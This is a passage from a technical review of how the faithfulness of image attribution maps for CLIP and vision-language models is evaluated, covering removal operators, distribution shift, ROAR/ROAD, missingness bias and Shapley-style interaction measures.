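| Grad-CAM, GAME, Grad-ECLIP | 1 | 1 |
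| M2IB | One per search step | One per search step |
| CCI | 8 | 0 |
| Hiding single patches of ViT-B/16 | 197 | 0 |
| Occlusion with squares of 10 × 10 pixels | About 500 | 0 |
| Random masking, as in RISE | Thousands | 0 |
| Eagle | 2,080 | 0 |

The figure for Eagle comes from Chen and colleagues' formula, |V|²/2 + |V|/2 for |V| superpixels, which appears to count candidate sets. Each candidate set S needs one run with only S visible and another with S hidden, so a direct implementation would need about twice as many runs as the formula gives. Doubling the number of superpixels roughly quadruples the number of runs.

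Attribution methods can differ greatly in running time. Huang and Chan measured 45.2 seconds per film review for Value Zeroing on Llama-3.1-8B, about 140 times the 0.32 seconds their gradient method took. Value Zeroing is slow because it hides one token at a time, which requires many runs. CCI avoids most of this extra time by hiding seven groups instead of 196 patches.

Occlusion can use less memory than gradient-based methods, because a backward pass has to keep intermediate values from the forward pass, and these take up a lot of space in a large generative model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Eagle needed 17.7 GB of GPU memory, while the gradient-based method iGOS++ needed 96.9 GB. A tester with one ordinary graphics card may therefore be able to run the slower method but not the faster one.

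The comparison also depends on the number of texts. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each text, so maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes take one forward run and 1,000 backward passes, whereas CCI's eight runs cover them all. CCI could therefore use more runs per image. Averaging it over ten different clusterings would take 71 runs, still far fewer than hiding every patch separately.

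## What it means to remove a region

An occlusion experiment compares a model's output with and without a region, but no pixel value means "nothing here", since black or grey pixels still appear as spots of that colour. The tester must therefore choose a removal operator, a rule for what the model receives in place of the region. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) see no clear reason to treat any of the usual replacements as a good stand-in for absence. The CCI study chooses a removal operator twice, once for its maps and once for its deletion test.

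### Removal operators

| Operator | What it removes | What it adds | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Colours, edges and texture | A harsh texture | The region's outline |
| Black, grey or mean colour | Colours, edges and texture | A flat area with sharp edges | The region's outline |
| Blur | Fine detail | Little | Rough colours and shapes |
| Inpainting | The original content | Invented content that suits the surroundings | Whatever the surroundings reveal about the region |
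| Dropping tokens | Everything the patches contain | No pixels, but more attention to the other patches | Gaps in the sequence of positions |

Black is a popular fill because inputs near zero seem neutral. Jain and colleagues point out that the choice is still arbitrary if the model has constant terms or if only part of the image is black. They measured how much colour matters with LIME, which hides random combinations of regions. They computed explanations with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, explanations made with different colours agreed hardly more than random ones did.

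Blurring a region preserves some of its content. Jain and colleagues blurred whole images with a standard deviation of 10 pixels and could still roughly make out the labels by eye. If blurring a region barely changes the output, the region may be unimportant, or the model may have recognised its blurred content.

Dropping tokens avoids another problem with replacement pixels. Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023) warn in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* that replacement values can introduce outlying features, which may push the output towards certain classes regardless of the original image.

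### Distribution shift and ROAR

A trained network is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data. Masked images usually don't, a mismatch called distribution shift. When accuracy falls during a deletion test, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the distribution shift.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these explanations in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact images classified 76.68 per cent of intact images correctly but only 0.5 per cent of altered ones. A second ResNet-50, trained on altered images, reached 63.53 per cent. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the first network could not use it.

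Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), applies this idea to attribution maps. They replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour, then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If a map is good, accuracy should fall further than when pixels are removed at random. They trained five networks for each method and percentage, on three datasets.

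Under ROAR, simple gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal, and often did worse. They also did no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. Without retraining, all three had seemed to work. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random removal.

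However, ROAR measures a different network from the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues argue that this is acceptable, because a fall in accuracy after retraining makes it very likely that the original model used the removed pixels. But if accuracy does not fall, the original model may still have relied on those pixels, because the retrained one can learn to use something else.

An invented example with three features shows how this can happen. Let z be the quantity whose sign determines the label and η an unrelated disturbance, both drawn from a standard normal distribution:

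$$x_1 = \tfrac{z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{z}{5} + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

Suppose the model has learned to compute x_2 − x_3, which equals z/5 and always gives the right label. Feature x_3 contains no information about the label, but the model uses it to cancel the disturbance. If the tester replaces x_3 with its mean, zero, the model computes z/5 + η and is right only about 56 per cent of the time. A model retrained without x_3 can compute x_2 − x_1 instead and still always be right. ROAR would therefore rate x_3 as unimportant, even though the original model depended on it.

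Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data of the same kind. Four of the 16 features carried the label, and all 16 carried a shared disturbance. When they removed the twelve uninformative features first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a failure of testing without retraining. But a least-squares model fitted to such data will generally use those twelve features to cancel the disturbance, so the fall in accuracy at least partly reflected the model's use of them. ROAR shows which features a network needs in order to learn the task, whereas faithfulness concerns the features that a particular network uses.

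ROAR would also be hard to apply to CLIP because it would require retraining the model on 400 million image-text pairs for every attribution method and every percentage of pixels removed.

### Missingness bias in vision transformers

Jain and colleagues examined how distribution shift affects individual predictions. They use the term "missingness bias" for changes in the output that the masking itself causes. They removed 16-by-16-pixel squares from 10,000 ImageNet images, painting the squares black for ResNet-50 and dropping the matching tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The remaining tokens kept their original position vectors.

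With half the squares black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which are reasonable descriptions of a grid of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient squares were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions mostly had little to do with the original ones. ViT-S kept its original prediction much longer, and when its prediction did change, it usually predicted a related class.

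This comparison changes both the network and the removal operator, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with squares painted black in an appendix. This biased ViT-S much less than it biased ResNet-50, but more than dropping tokens did, so both the architecture and the operator contributed to the improvement. CLIP ViT-B/16 is also a vision transformer, so the noise in the CCI study's deletion test may do less damage than it would in a convolutional network, but Jain and colleagues did not test CLIP.

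A further experiment tested whether missingness bias can hide the difference between good and bad maps. It removed the regions that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, random rankings changed the prediction about as fast as LIME explanations made for that network. On ViT-S with dropped tokens, the network's own explanations worked best, followed by those of a second ViT-S trained from a different random start. Random rankings and the explanations made for ResNet-50 had little effect. Because the ViT-S test distinguished the network's own maps from those of other networks, it must be measuring something specific to the network.

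Jain and colleagues removed whole objects, which is closer to hiding a cluster. They took 21,634 images from the COCO dataset that contained people and removed the people, except where another object's box overlapped them. They checked whether the networks still listed the same other objects. The transformer's lists changed less than ResNet-50's. An unchanged list isn't always the right result, though, because a person can be real evidence that a tie or a skateboard is present.

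The deletion scores in the CCI study are partly protected against missingness bias because every method replaces the same number of pixels with noise at each step. Any decline that depends only on the amount of noise therefore affects all methods equally, but the arrangement of the noise still differs between them. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the decline in such tests to both the information in the removed pixels and the isolation of the remaining ones. Scattered noise isolates more pixels than a compact block does, which is another reason the order of tied pixels can affect CCI's score.

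### The shape of the hole

Masking can also leave too much information. If a map identifies a bird perfectly and the tester fills the bird with grey, the grey area still has the bird's shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that this leakage strongly affects the results of pixel-removal tests.

Let Y be the class, M the mask and x_kept the pixels that remain. The information about the class in the mask and the remaining pixels together is

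$$I(Y; M, x_{\text{kept}}) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; x_{\text{kept}} \mid M)$$

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right is the information carried by the hole's shape alone. Leakage is particularly harmful to ROAR because the retrained network can learn these shapes. A perfect map could leave silhouettes so clear that accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already mentioned the positions of missing pixels as an extra cue for the retrained network.

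Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a linear combination of its neighbours plus some noise, which makes the hole harder to detect. ROAD does not retrain the network and takes up to 99 per cent less computation than tests that do. Different versions of the test also more often identify the same attribution method as best.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that ROAR and ROAD both tend to give better scores to spatially blurry masks. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, they processed finished attribution maps without access to the model or the data. This processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score, and they attribute the improvement to blurring. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported that smoothing one method's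 maps raised its ROAR performance to about the level of Grad-CAM.

The preference probably arises because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. The network can infer scattered missing pixels from the pixels between them, but it can't infer a whole missing area. CCI gives every patch in a cluster the same weight, so removing pixels according to its maps also removes large areas. A good ROAR or ROAD score for CCI would need to be compared with that of a control, such as a Grad-ECLIP map smoothed to the same degree.

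#### Silhouettes of clusters

Clusters are more prone to this leakage than square blocks because they are meant to follow the content of the image. If a cluster covers a swan on a lake and the tester fills it with noise, a noisy swan shape remains on the water. CLIP may still match the picture with "swan", in which case the measured drop understates how much the swan mattered. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels the outline is coarse, so a long neck may remain visible as a column of squares while finer features disappear.

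Dropping the tokens removes this outline from the pixels, but each remaining token still carries a vector for its position, so the set of positions shows exactly which patches are missing. CLIP might have learned to recognise silhouettes from drawings and cut-out figures, but it always received complete grids, so it had no chance to learn what a swan-shaped gap means. Leakage through dropped tokens is therefore probably weaker than leakage through noise, at least until someone retrains the model with gaps.

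A tester can measure the leakage from noise by putting the noise-filled swan shape on an unrelated background and comparing its similarity to "swan" with that of a shapeless area of noise of the same size, since any difference comes from the outline.

### Does blocking attention preserve the input distribution?

Agarwal and colleagues criticise earlier perturbation methods for depending on black patches, noise or blur. They write that CCI avoids pixel-level artefacts and preserves the input distribution because it reduces attention to patch tokens instead. CCI's maps do avoid these artefacts, though their deletion test reintroduces noise. CCI also preserves the input distribution in the sense that the pixels do not change, but it matters more whether the computation stays within the range that training prepared the model for.

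Blocking attention to a cluster in every layer gives the same result as dropping its tokens. With an average cluster hidden, CLIP ViT-B/16 effectively works with 168 patches, but the original CLIP always had all 196 during training. An incomplete set of tokens is therefore also a distribution shift, and the paper doesn't test how much it matters. If CCI blocks attention only in the last layer, the earlier layers work normally, but the last layer still combines fewer patches than it did in training.

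The best evidence for the claim comes from Jain and colleagues, who trained a second ViT-S with half the tokens missing at random and compared it with the standard one. As they removed more of the image, the two networks' predictions changed at similar rates, whereas retraining made a large difference to ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues concluded that vision transformers do not need retraining for this kind of test.

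That conclusion may not carry over to CCI. ViT-S was trained to choose among fixed classes, and the experiment counted how often its label changed. CCI uses small changes in cosine similarity, which can occur without a change of label. In the invented example with a bird, water, rocks and sky, the true drops were 0.10, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01. Suppose removing any region's tokens lowers the similarity by an extra 0.02, regardless of what the region shows. The measured drops become 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The bird's weight falls from 0.77 to 0.57, and the sky changes from evidence against the text to weak evidence for it.

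A constant bias doesn't change the ranking of clusters, but if the bias grows with the number of missing patches, large clusters will look more important than they are. A tester can estimate this bias by hiding random sets with as many patches as each cluster. The estimate is imperfect because random sets also contain evidence and leave scattered gaps.

#### An audit of CCI's masking

In *Beyond Mean Foils*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of CCI's masking are specific to the right class. They ran CCI with eight clusters on 27,708 COCO images and 1,943 VOC images, using CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. They blocked attention to each cluster in every layer and head, then selected the cluster in each image whose removal most reduced the match with the target, such as "dog".

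They then kept the cases in which at least half of the cluster lay inside the target's box and the target's score fell by more than the average drop across the other classes. In 64 to 65 per cent of these cases on COCO and 41 to 42 per cent on VOC, at least one other class's score fell even more than the target's. COCO has 79 other classes and VOC has 19, which probably explains part of the difference. Excluding the classes that annotators had marked in the image lowered the rates by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the presence of other objects explains little of the result.

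Some of the failures are small. CLIP multiplies its cosine similarities by at most 100, so a margin of 0.5 on the scale Liu and colleagues use corresponds to a cosine difference of about 0.005. With a threshold of 0.5, 35 to 36 per cent of the COCO cases and 12 to 14 per cent of the VOC cases still fail.

The audit cannot show whether masking causes a distribution shift. A bias that lowers every class equally cancels out in the comparison between the target and its rivals, so it cannot affect whether these failures occur. An uneven bias could cause them, but so could ordinary similarity between classes. Hiding a dog may reduce the match with "cat" more than the match with "dog" because cats and dogs both have fur and ears. The failures do show that a large similarity drop over an object is not necessarily specific to that object's class.

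Choosing a different cluster rarely helps. None of the eight clusters passes the comparison with the strongest rival in 92 to 94 per cent of the COCO failures and 69 to 73 per cent of the VOC failures.

### Agreement between faithfulness scores

Scores that measure faithfulness well should usually agree about which map is better. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) tested the scores for inter-rater reliability, inter-method reliability and internal consistency, which is agreement among measures meant to capture the same thing. It found them unreliable for the model it tested. The paper warns that the causes are hard to separate, because a result depends on the model, the attribution method and the score together, and it advises developers not to rely on a single score.

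Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) report in *EvalAttAI* that deletion and insertion give contradictory results. They tested six attribution methods on three classifiers with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They removed or restored pixels in steps of 5 per cent, up to 45 per cent, and filled missing pixels with the mean colour. They suspect that the two tests may not measure the same thing. Some disagreement is expected even without distribution shift, because different kinds of map score well on the two tests.

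Their own alternative avoids removing pixels. They add a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image and measure how much accuracy falls. This keeps the image almost unchanged but strongly favours one kind of map. For a small change in the direction of map **a**, scaled by ε, the change in the output F is approximately

$$F(x + \varepsilon \mathbf{a}) - F(x) \approx \varepsilon\, \nabla F(x)^\top \mathbf{a}$$

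Among maps of equal length, this is largest in magnitude when **a** points along the gradient. A plain gradient map should therefore do well almost by construction, and Nielsen and colleagues found that it did best. The test is circular in the same way as an occlusion test of an occlusion map. It also reveals little about CCI, since adding a CCI map to a photograph only changes the brightness of whole clusters.

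The shape of a curve can reveal problems that a single score does not show. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation in a deletion test with inpainted pixels. The curve for integrated gradients fell by far the fastest at first, but then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, inputs in which tiny changes mislead a network, and notes that the other two methods do not have this problem. A steep initial fall may therefore come from removing pixels that the network is unusually sensitive to, even if they contain little of the evidence for the class.

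CCI leads on both deletion and insertion, so this contradiction does not appear in Agarwal and colleagues' results. But both tests use unusual images, one with noise and the other with a blank canvas. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that evaluates attribution methods across several settings. A useful version for CCI would repeat the deletion test with noise, mean colour and dropped tokens, and check whether the methods keep the same ranking.

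### Inpainting and fine-tuning as remedies

The tester can reduce distribution shift either by making the altered image look normal or by preparing the model for altered images.

Inpainting does the first. Ideally, she would average the output over everything that could plausibly occupy the region, given the rest of the picture:

$$F_{-C}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_C \sim p(x_C \mid x_{\text{rest}})}\big[F(\tilde{x}_C, x_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

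Here x_rest is the visible part of the image and x̃_C is a possible filling for cluster C. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a much simpler approximation: Telea, a classical algorithm that produces one filling from the surrounding pixels. It does this to limit a classifier's uncontrolled behaviour on images unlike any it has seen.

A better inpainting model makes the picture look more natural, but it may also restore the evidence the tester removed. If the tester hides a bird's body and leaves its head, a good model will probably generate a new body. The classifier's output then hardly changes, even though it may have relied on the body. Removing whole clusters reduces this problem. If the tester removes all the water around a bird at once, less of the picture suggests water, and the model may fill the region with grass or sand. Removing the bird creates a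 different problem, because the model is likely to fill the gap with more water. If CLIP associates water with "water ouzel", the extra water can raise the picture's similarity to that label and make the bird look less important than it is.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) take the second approach for text in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tune the language model RoBERTa on batches in which half the examples are intact and the other half have a random share of their words masked, anywhere from none to all. The model thus learns to handle masked inputs. A statistical test then compares the model's internal vectors for a masked input with those for validation data and gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the input is in-distribution. The test can detect that an input is out-of-distribution, but it cannot prove that an input is in-distribution.

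Madsen and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 datasets and nine attribution methods. Methods that hide words became consistently more faithful and generally did better than gradient methods. Unlike ROAR, the procedure needs only one round of fine-tuning and tests the same model that produces the explanations.

A similar procedure would fine-tune CLIP on image-text pairs with random patches missing. Some images should have whole clusters missing, since a model that handles scattered gaps may still perform poorly with one large gap. The tester could then compare CCI maps before and after fine-tuning. If the cluster rankings stayed the same on most images, missing tokens would be an unlikely cause of the original results. If the rankings changed, the new maps would describe the fine-tuned model, so they would help only someone willing to use it instead of the original.

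## Redundant and interacting evidence

The effect of hiding a cluster depends on what else is visible, so the score drop from hiding one cluster at a time is unreliable even with a perfect removal operator. If a classifier can recognise a goldfish from either the fish or its bowl, the two are redundant. Hiding only one barely lowers the score, so a map built from single-cluster drops misses both. With synergy, two clusters provide evidence only together, so hiding either one removes their joint effect, and the single-cluster drops overstate what each contributes.

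### Two games with two clusters

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are clusters, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the clusters in the set S are visible. Suppose an image has two clusters, A and B, and the output is either 0 or 1.

| Visible clusters | Output if either suffices | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
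| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The fish and the bowl fit the middle column. The right-hand column would describe a model that outputs "water ouzel" only when both a small dark bird and a stream are visible.

Occlusion compares the last row with the rows that lack one cluster. If either cluster is enough on its own, both drops are 0, even though hiding both clusters would remove the entire output. If both are needed, each drop is 1, so the drops sum to twice the output. CCI's normalisation turns two drops of 1 into reasonable weights of ½ each. However, two drops of 0 leave the weights undefined, and two tiny drops would give a map that looks as definite as any other.

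The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a player's effect over every order in which the players could appear. For *n* clusters forming the set N, the value of cluster *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

With two clusters, only two orders are possible, and the formula reduces to

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big]$$

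The left bracket is the gain from showing A alone, and the right bracket is the drop from hiding A. If either cluster suffices, these are 1 and 0; if both are needed, they are 0 and 1. The Shapley value is therefore ½ for each cluster in both cases, and the two values sum to the full output.

Because the values are the same in both games, a Shapley map cannot show whether the clusters are substitutes or partners. Their interaction can:

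$$I_{AB} = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

The interaction between two clusters is the model's score with both visible, minus its score with only the first visible, minus its score with only the second visible, plus its score with neither visible. If the score is 1 when the visible evidence suffices and 0 otherwise, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either cluster suffices and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are needed.

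Redundancy and synergy can also occur in the same image. Suppose K-means splits the stream into two clusters, and the model needs the bird and at least one of the stream clusters. The single drops are 1 for the bird and 0 for each stream cluster, so CCI would give the bird all the weight. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the bird and 1/6 for each stream cluster. If K-means had put all the water into one cluster, its single drop would also have been 1. Grouping similar patches therefore reduces the problem, but it doesn't help with a fish and a bowl, which usually fall into different clusters because they look different.

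With seven clusters, a tester can compute exact Shapley values by running all 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A shorter check hides each cluster and each of the 21 pairs, which takes 29 runs including the full image. If Δ_AB is the drop from hiding A and B together, then Δ_A + Δ_B − Δ_AB is their interaction with everything else visible. This check can miss redundancy among three or more clusters, because if any one of three is enough, hiding two changes nothing. The full calculation detects this redundancy, but many of its runs hide most of the image, where missingness bias is likely to be worse.

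### Causal overdetermination in ViT-CX

Xie and colleagues use the term "causal overdetermination" for images in which several small patches are each enough for the correct prediction. They looked for it in the ImageNet validation set by running ViT-B/16 on images masked by their method, ViT-CX. In 20.95 per cent of the images, the average mask score was above 0.9, so the classifier still recognised the class under most masks.

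Overdetermination aggravates pixel coverage bias, the advantage of pixels that many masks leave visible. Let s_i be the score of mask M_i, μ the average score over *n* masks, β_i = s_i − μ, and ρ(x) the average visibility of pixel *x* over the masks. Then

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i M_i(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i M_i(x) + \mu\, n\, \rho(x)$$

When nearly all the scores are close to 1, the β_i are small and the last term dominates. The map then mostly shows how often the masks left each pixel visible. Xie and colleagues correct for this by dividing S(x) by ρ(x), which turns the last term into μn, the same number for every pixel. Rescaling the map to [0, 1] removes that constant, leaving only the differences between mask scores.

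On DeiT-B, another vision transformer, the correction improved the deletion AUC from 0.303 to 0.211 and the insertion AUC from 0.727 to 0.802. The highest point of the map fell inside the annotated box in 86.93 per cent of cases, up from 74.37 per cent.

The 20.95 per cent figure probably overstates how often small patches suffice. ViT-CX masks are soft, and many show much the same content. A high average score may mean only that most masks leave the object recognisable.

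The correction removes the bias from uneven visibility, but it doesn't measure interactions. ViT-CX scores what a mask leaves visible, so it can detect redundant evidence, which occlusion misses. But it misses clusters that the model needs together, because showing only one of them produces no output.

### Pairs of patches and words in CLIP

FIxLIP measures interactions directly, and it includes the words of the text as players. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, define v(M) as CLIP's image-text similarity when only the image patches and text tokens in the set M remain. They approximate it with a constant, one number per token and one number per pair:

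$$\hat{v}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

FIxLIP fits these numbers by masking image and text tokens at random many times, keeping each one with probability *p*, and minimising the average squared error between v and v̂. A high *p* gives more weight to nearly complete inputs, which should reduce distribution shift.

The pair terms can be folded back into one score per token, e_i + p Σ_j e_ij, called the weighted Banzhaf value. In the games with two clusters, this gives

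$$(1-p)\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + p\,\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big]$$

At *p* = ½ this equals the Shapley value. As *p* approaches 1, it approaches the single drop that CCI measures, and as *p* approaches 0, it approaches the gain from showing the cluster alone. At *p* = 0.7, each cluster scores 0.3 if either suffices and 0.7 if both are needed. Favoring nearly complete images therefore also makes the single scores partly miss redundant evidence, as occlusion does. The pair term still distinguishes the two cases, with −1 for redundancy and +1 for synergy.

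In one CLIP match, the strongest pairwise interaction was between the word "doll" and an image patch showing the word "dollar". A map of the image alone might have highlighted that patch without showing which word it supported.

#### An extended deletion test

An ordinary deletion test needs a single ranking of the tokens, but with interactions the best set of two tokens need not contain the best single token. Suppose A alone gives an output of 0.5, while B and C give 1 together and nothing separately. The best single token is A, and the best pair is B and C. Baniecki and colleagues therefore let the explanation choose a new set at every size. For each *k*, they take the set of *k* tokens with the highest predicted similarity and the set with the lowest, run the model on both, and add up the differences:

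$$\text{AID} = \sum_{k} \big[v(M_{\max,k}) - v(M_{\min,k})\big]$$

AID stands for the area between the insertion and deletion curves. The sets follow a map's ordinary ranking unless the map has pair terms, in which case a greedy search looks for suitable sets because checking all of them would take too long.

On 1,000 image-text pairs from MS COCO, FIxLIP scored better than GAME, Grad-ECLIP and exCLIP, which models only pairs of one patch and one word. At *p* = 0.7 its curves were better over the first half of deletion, and at *p* = 0.3 over the second half. This fits the design, since a higher *p* concentrates the training masks on nearly complete inputs. It is also a sign of circularity, because FIxLIP learns from masked similarities and the test measures how well it predicts them.

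Another test depends less on masking. Baniecki and colleagues combined four pictures into one image and paired it with a text naming one to four of the objects. They then measured the share of an explanation's total weight that links each word positively to its own picture or negatively to the others. Random attribution scores 0.25.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
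| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| exCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, *p* = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

A single score per patch works poorly with several objects because it cannot indicate which word the patch supports. A tester could partly avoid this by making a separate map for each object name, which CCI can do without rerunning the image encoder. The test also assumes that CLIP connects each word with the right picture, so it measures plausibility as well as explanation quality.

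#### The cost of pairs

For CLIP ViT-B/16, an input of 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs of tokens. Baniecki and colleagues reduce this to 2,556 by keeping only the 72 tokens with the largest single effects, or to 5,880 by considering only pairs of a patch and a text token.

Baniecki and colleagues also exploit the fact that CLIP encodes images and texts separately. Encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts takes 2,000 encoder runs and gives a million image-text similarities. They used about 2.1 million similarities per explanation. Encoding the two separately made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. FIxLIP is still slower than gradient maps, which take about a second. It also becomes less faithful as the number of tokens grows, and it does not model interactions among three or more tokens.

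With clusters, the method would require much less computation. Seven clusters have 21 pairs, and for a fixed text, the 128 possible masks would provide all the data needed to fit the pairwise interactions. A follow-up, *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026), applies the FIxLIP game to a medical variant of CLIP and again uses image patches as players.

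### Shapley values for generated answers

FIxLIP's shortcut does not work for LLaVA, where the language model processes the image and the question together. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, reduce the computation by replacing the model with a small two-layer network. They divide the image into 12 by 12 patches, hide random combinations of them 1,000 times and record the probability of the original answer each time. They then train the network to predict that probability from which patches are visible. The method estimates Shapley values by running this network on sampled combinations, which takes far less computation than running LLaVA again.

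Zhu and colleagues tested the maps on the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, using POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present in an image. Removing the 10 per cent of pixels that a map ranked highest sharply reduced the probability of the answer, while removing the 90 per cent ranked lowest hardly changed it. In a picture of a traffic light, removing the top 10 per cent lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer by about 0.6.

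These results show that a small part of the image can strongly affect a generated answer, but they do not establish that Shapley values find that part better than simpler methods do. The study compares Zhu and colleagues' method only with LVLM-Interpret, a tool based mainly on attention. The comparison tests plausibility, by measuring how close the highest-ranked patch is to patches that people chose. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average distance was 0.9 patch widths for Zhu and colleagues' method and 3.6 for LVLM-Interpret.

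The small network may also be least reliable for many of the masks that the Shapley value depends on. If each of the 144 patches has an even chance of being visible, almost all the random masks show between 54 and 90 patches. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of visible patches from 0 to 143, so about three quarters of the weight would lie outside that range. The network would have to extrapolate to predict how LLaVA responds to nearly empty and nearly complete images.

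Even with these approximations, computing one map took about 150 seconds for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 200 seconds for the 13B version on four RTX 4090 graphics cards.

### Redundancy between image and question

A generative model can also use evidence in the question. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, argue that this makes ordinary deletion and insertion scores unreliable. If a model gives the right answer with probability 1 from either the image or the question alone, the probability stays at 1 however much of the image the tester hides. A perfect map and a random map then both have a deletion AUC of 1, the worst possible score, and an insertion AUC of 1, the best possible score.

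Ky and colleagues use the question "Is there a tennis racket?" to illustrate the problem. Instead of an attribution map, they use a human-drawn box around the object, which they call an oracle. Deleting the patches in the box leaves the curve nearly flat. They take this as evidence that the text sustains the answer.

But the box marks the racket, which may not be what the model relied on. The model might infer the racket from a tennis court, in which case a map that marks only the racket should produce a flat curve. It might also still recognise the racket after deletion, because Ky and colleagues strongly blur the deleted patches. Zhu and colleagues obtained steep curves on the same type of question when they removed the patches that most affected LLaVA's answer, so the wording of the question alone does not make the curve flat.

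#### Conflicting rankings

Ky and colleagues then compared eight attribution methods and random attribution on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5. The questions came from RePOPE, which is a corrected version of POPE, and from the multiple-choice benchmarks CVBench and MMStar. For each method they computed insertion minus deletion twice, once by hiding image patches and once by hiding words in the question.

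The two resulting rankings of methods had a Kendall correlation of τ = −0.06. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For nine methods, −0.06 means 17 pairs were in the same order and 19 were in opposite orders. The correlations on RePOPE (0.22) and MMStar (0.50) were not statistically significant.

Ky and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the evaluation. The disagreement does show that a good image score doesn't guarantee a good text score. However, two accurate tests would also rank a method differently if it were good at finding relevant patches but bad at finding relevant words.

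Random attribution should average about zero on insertion minus deletion, because both tests then show the model random parts of the input. It does on images, but on the words of RePOPE questions it scored −0.633 with LLaVA-1.5, so the insertion and deletion runs probably differed in something besides the order of the words. On Qwen2.5-VL, the image scores of all nine methods lay between −0.008 and 0.008, so their ranking means little.

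### A score for synergy

As an alternative, Ky and colleagues propose Synergistic Faithfulness, which hides parts of the image and the question both separately and together. Let I_k and T_k be the share *k* of patches and words that a map ranks highest, f the probability of the answer, and ∅ a fully masked image or question. The score averages a deletion part and an insertion part:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{syn}_{\text{del}}(k) &= f(I \setminus I_k, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k, T) - f(I, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T) \\ \text{syn}_{\text{ins}}(k) &= f(I_k, T_k) - f(I_k, \emptyset) - f(\emptyset, T_k) + f(\emptyset, \emptyset) \\ \mathcal{F}_{\text{syn}} &= \tfrac{1}{2} \int_0^1 \big[\text{syn}_{\text{del}}(k) + \text{syn}_{\text{ins}}(k)\big]\, dk \end{aligned}$$

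Each part has the same form as the interaction I_AB. To apply it to the two games, let A be one decisive patch and B one decisive word. Once I_k contains the patch and T_k the word, the parts are

| Game | Deletion part | Insertion part |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |
| Either suffices | 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

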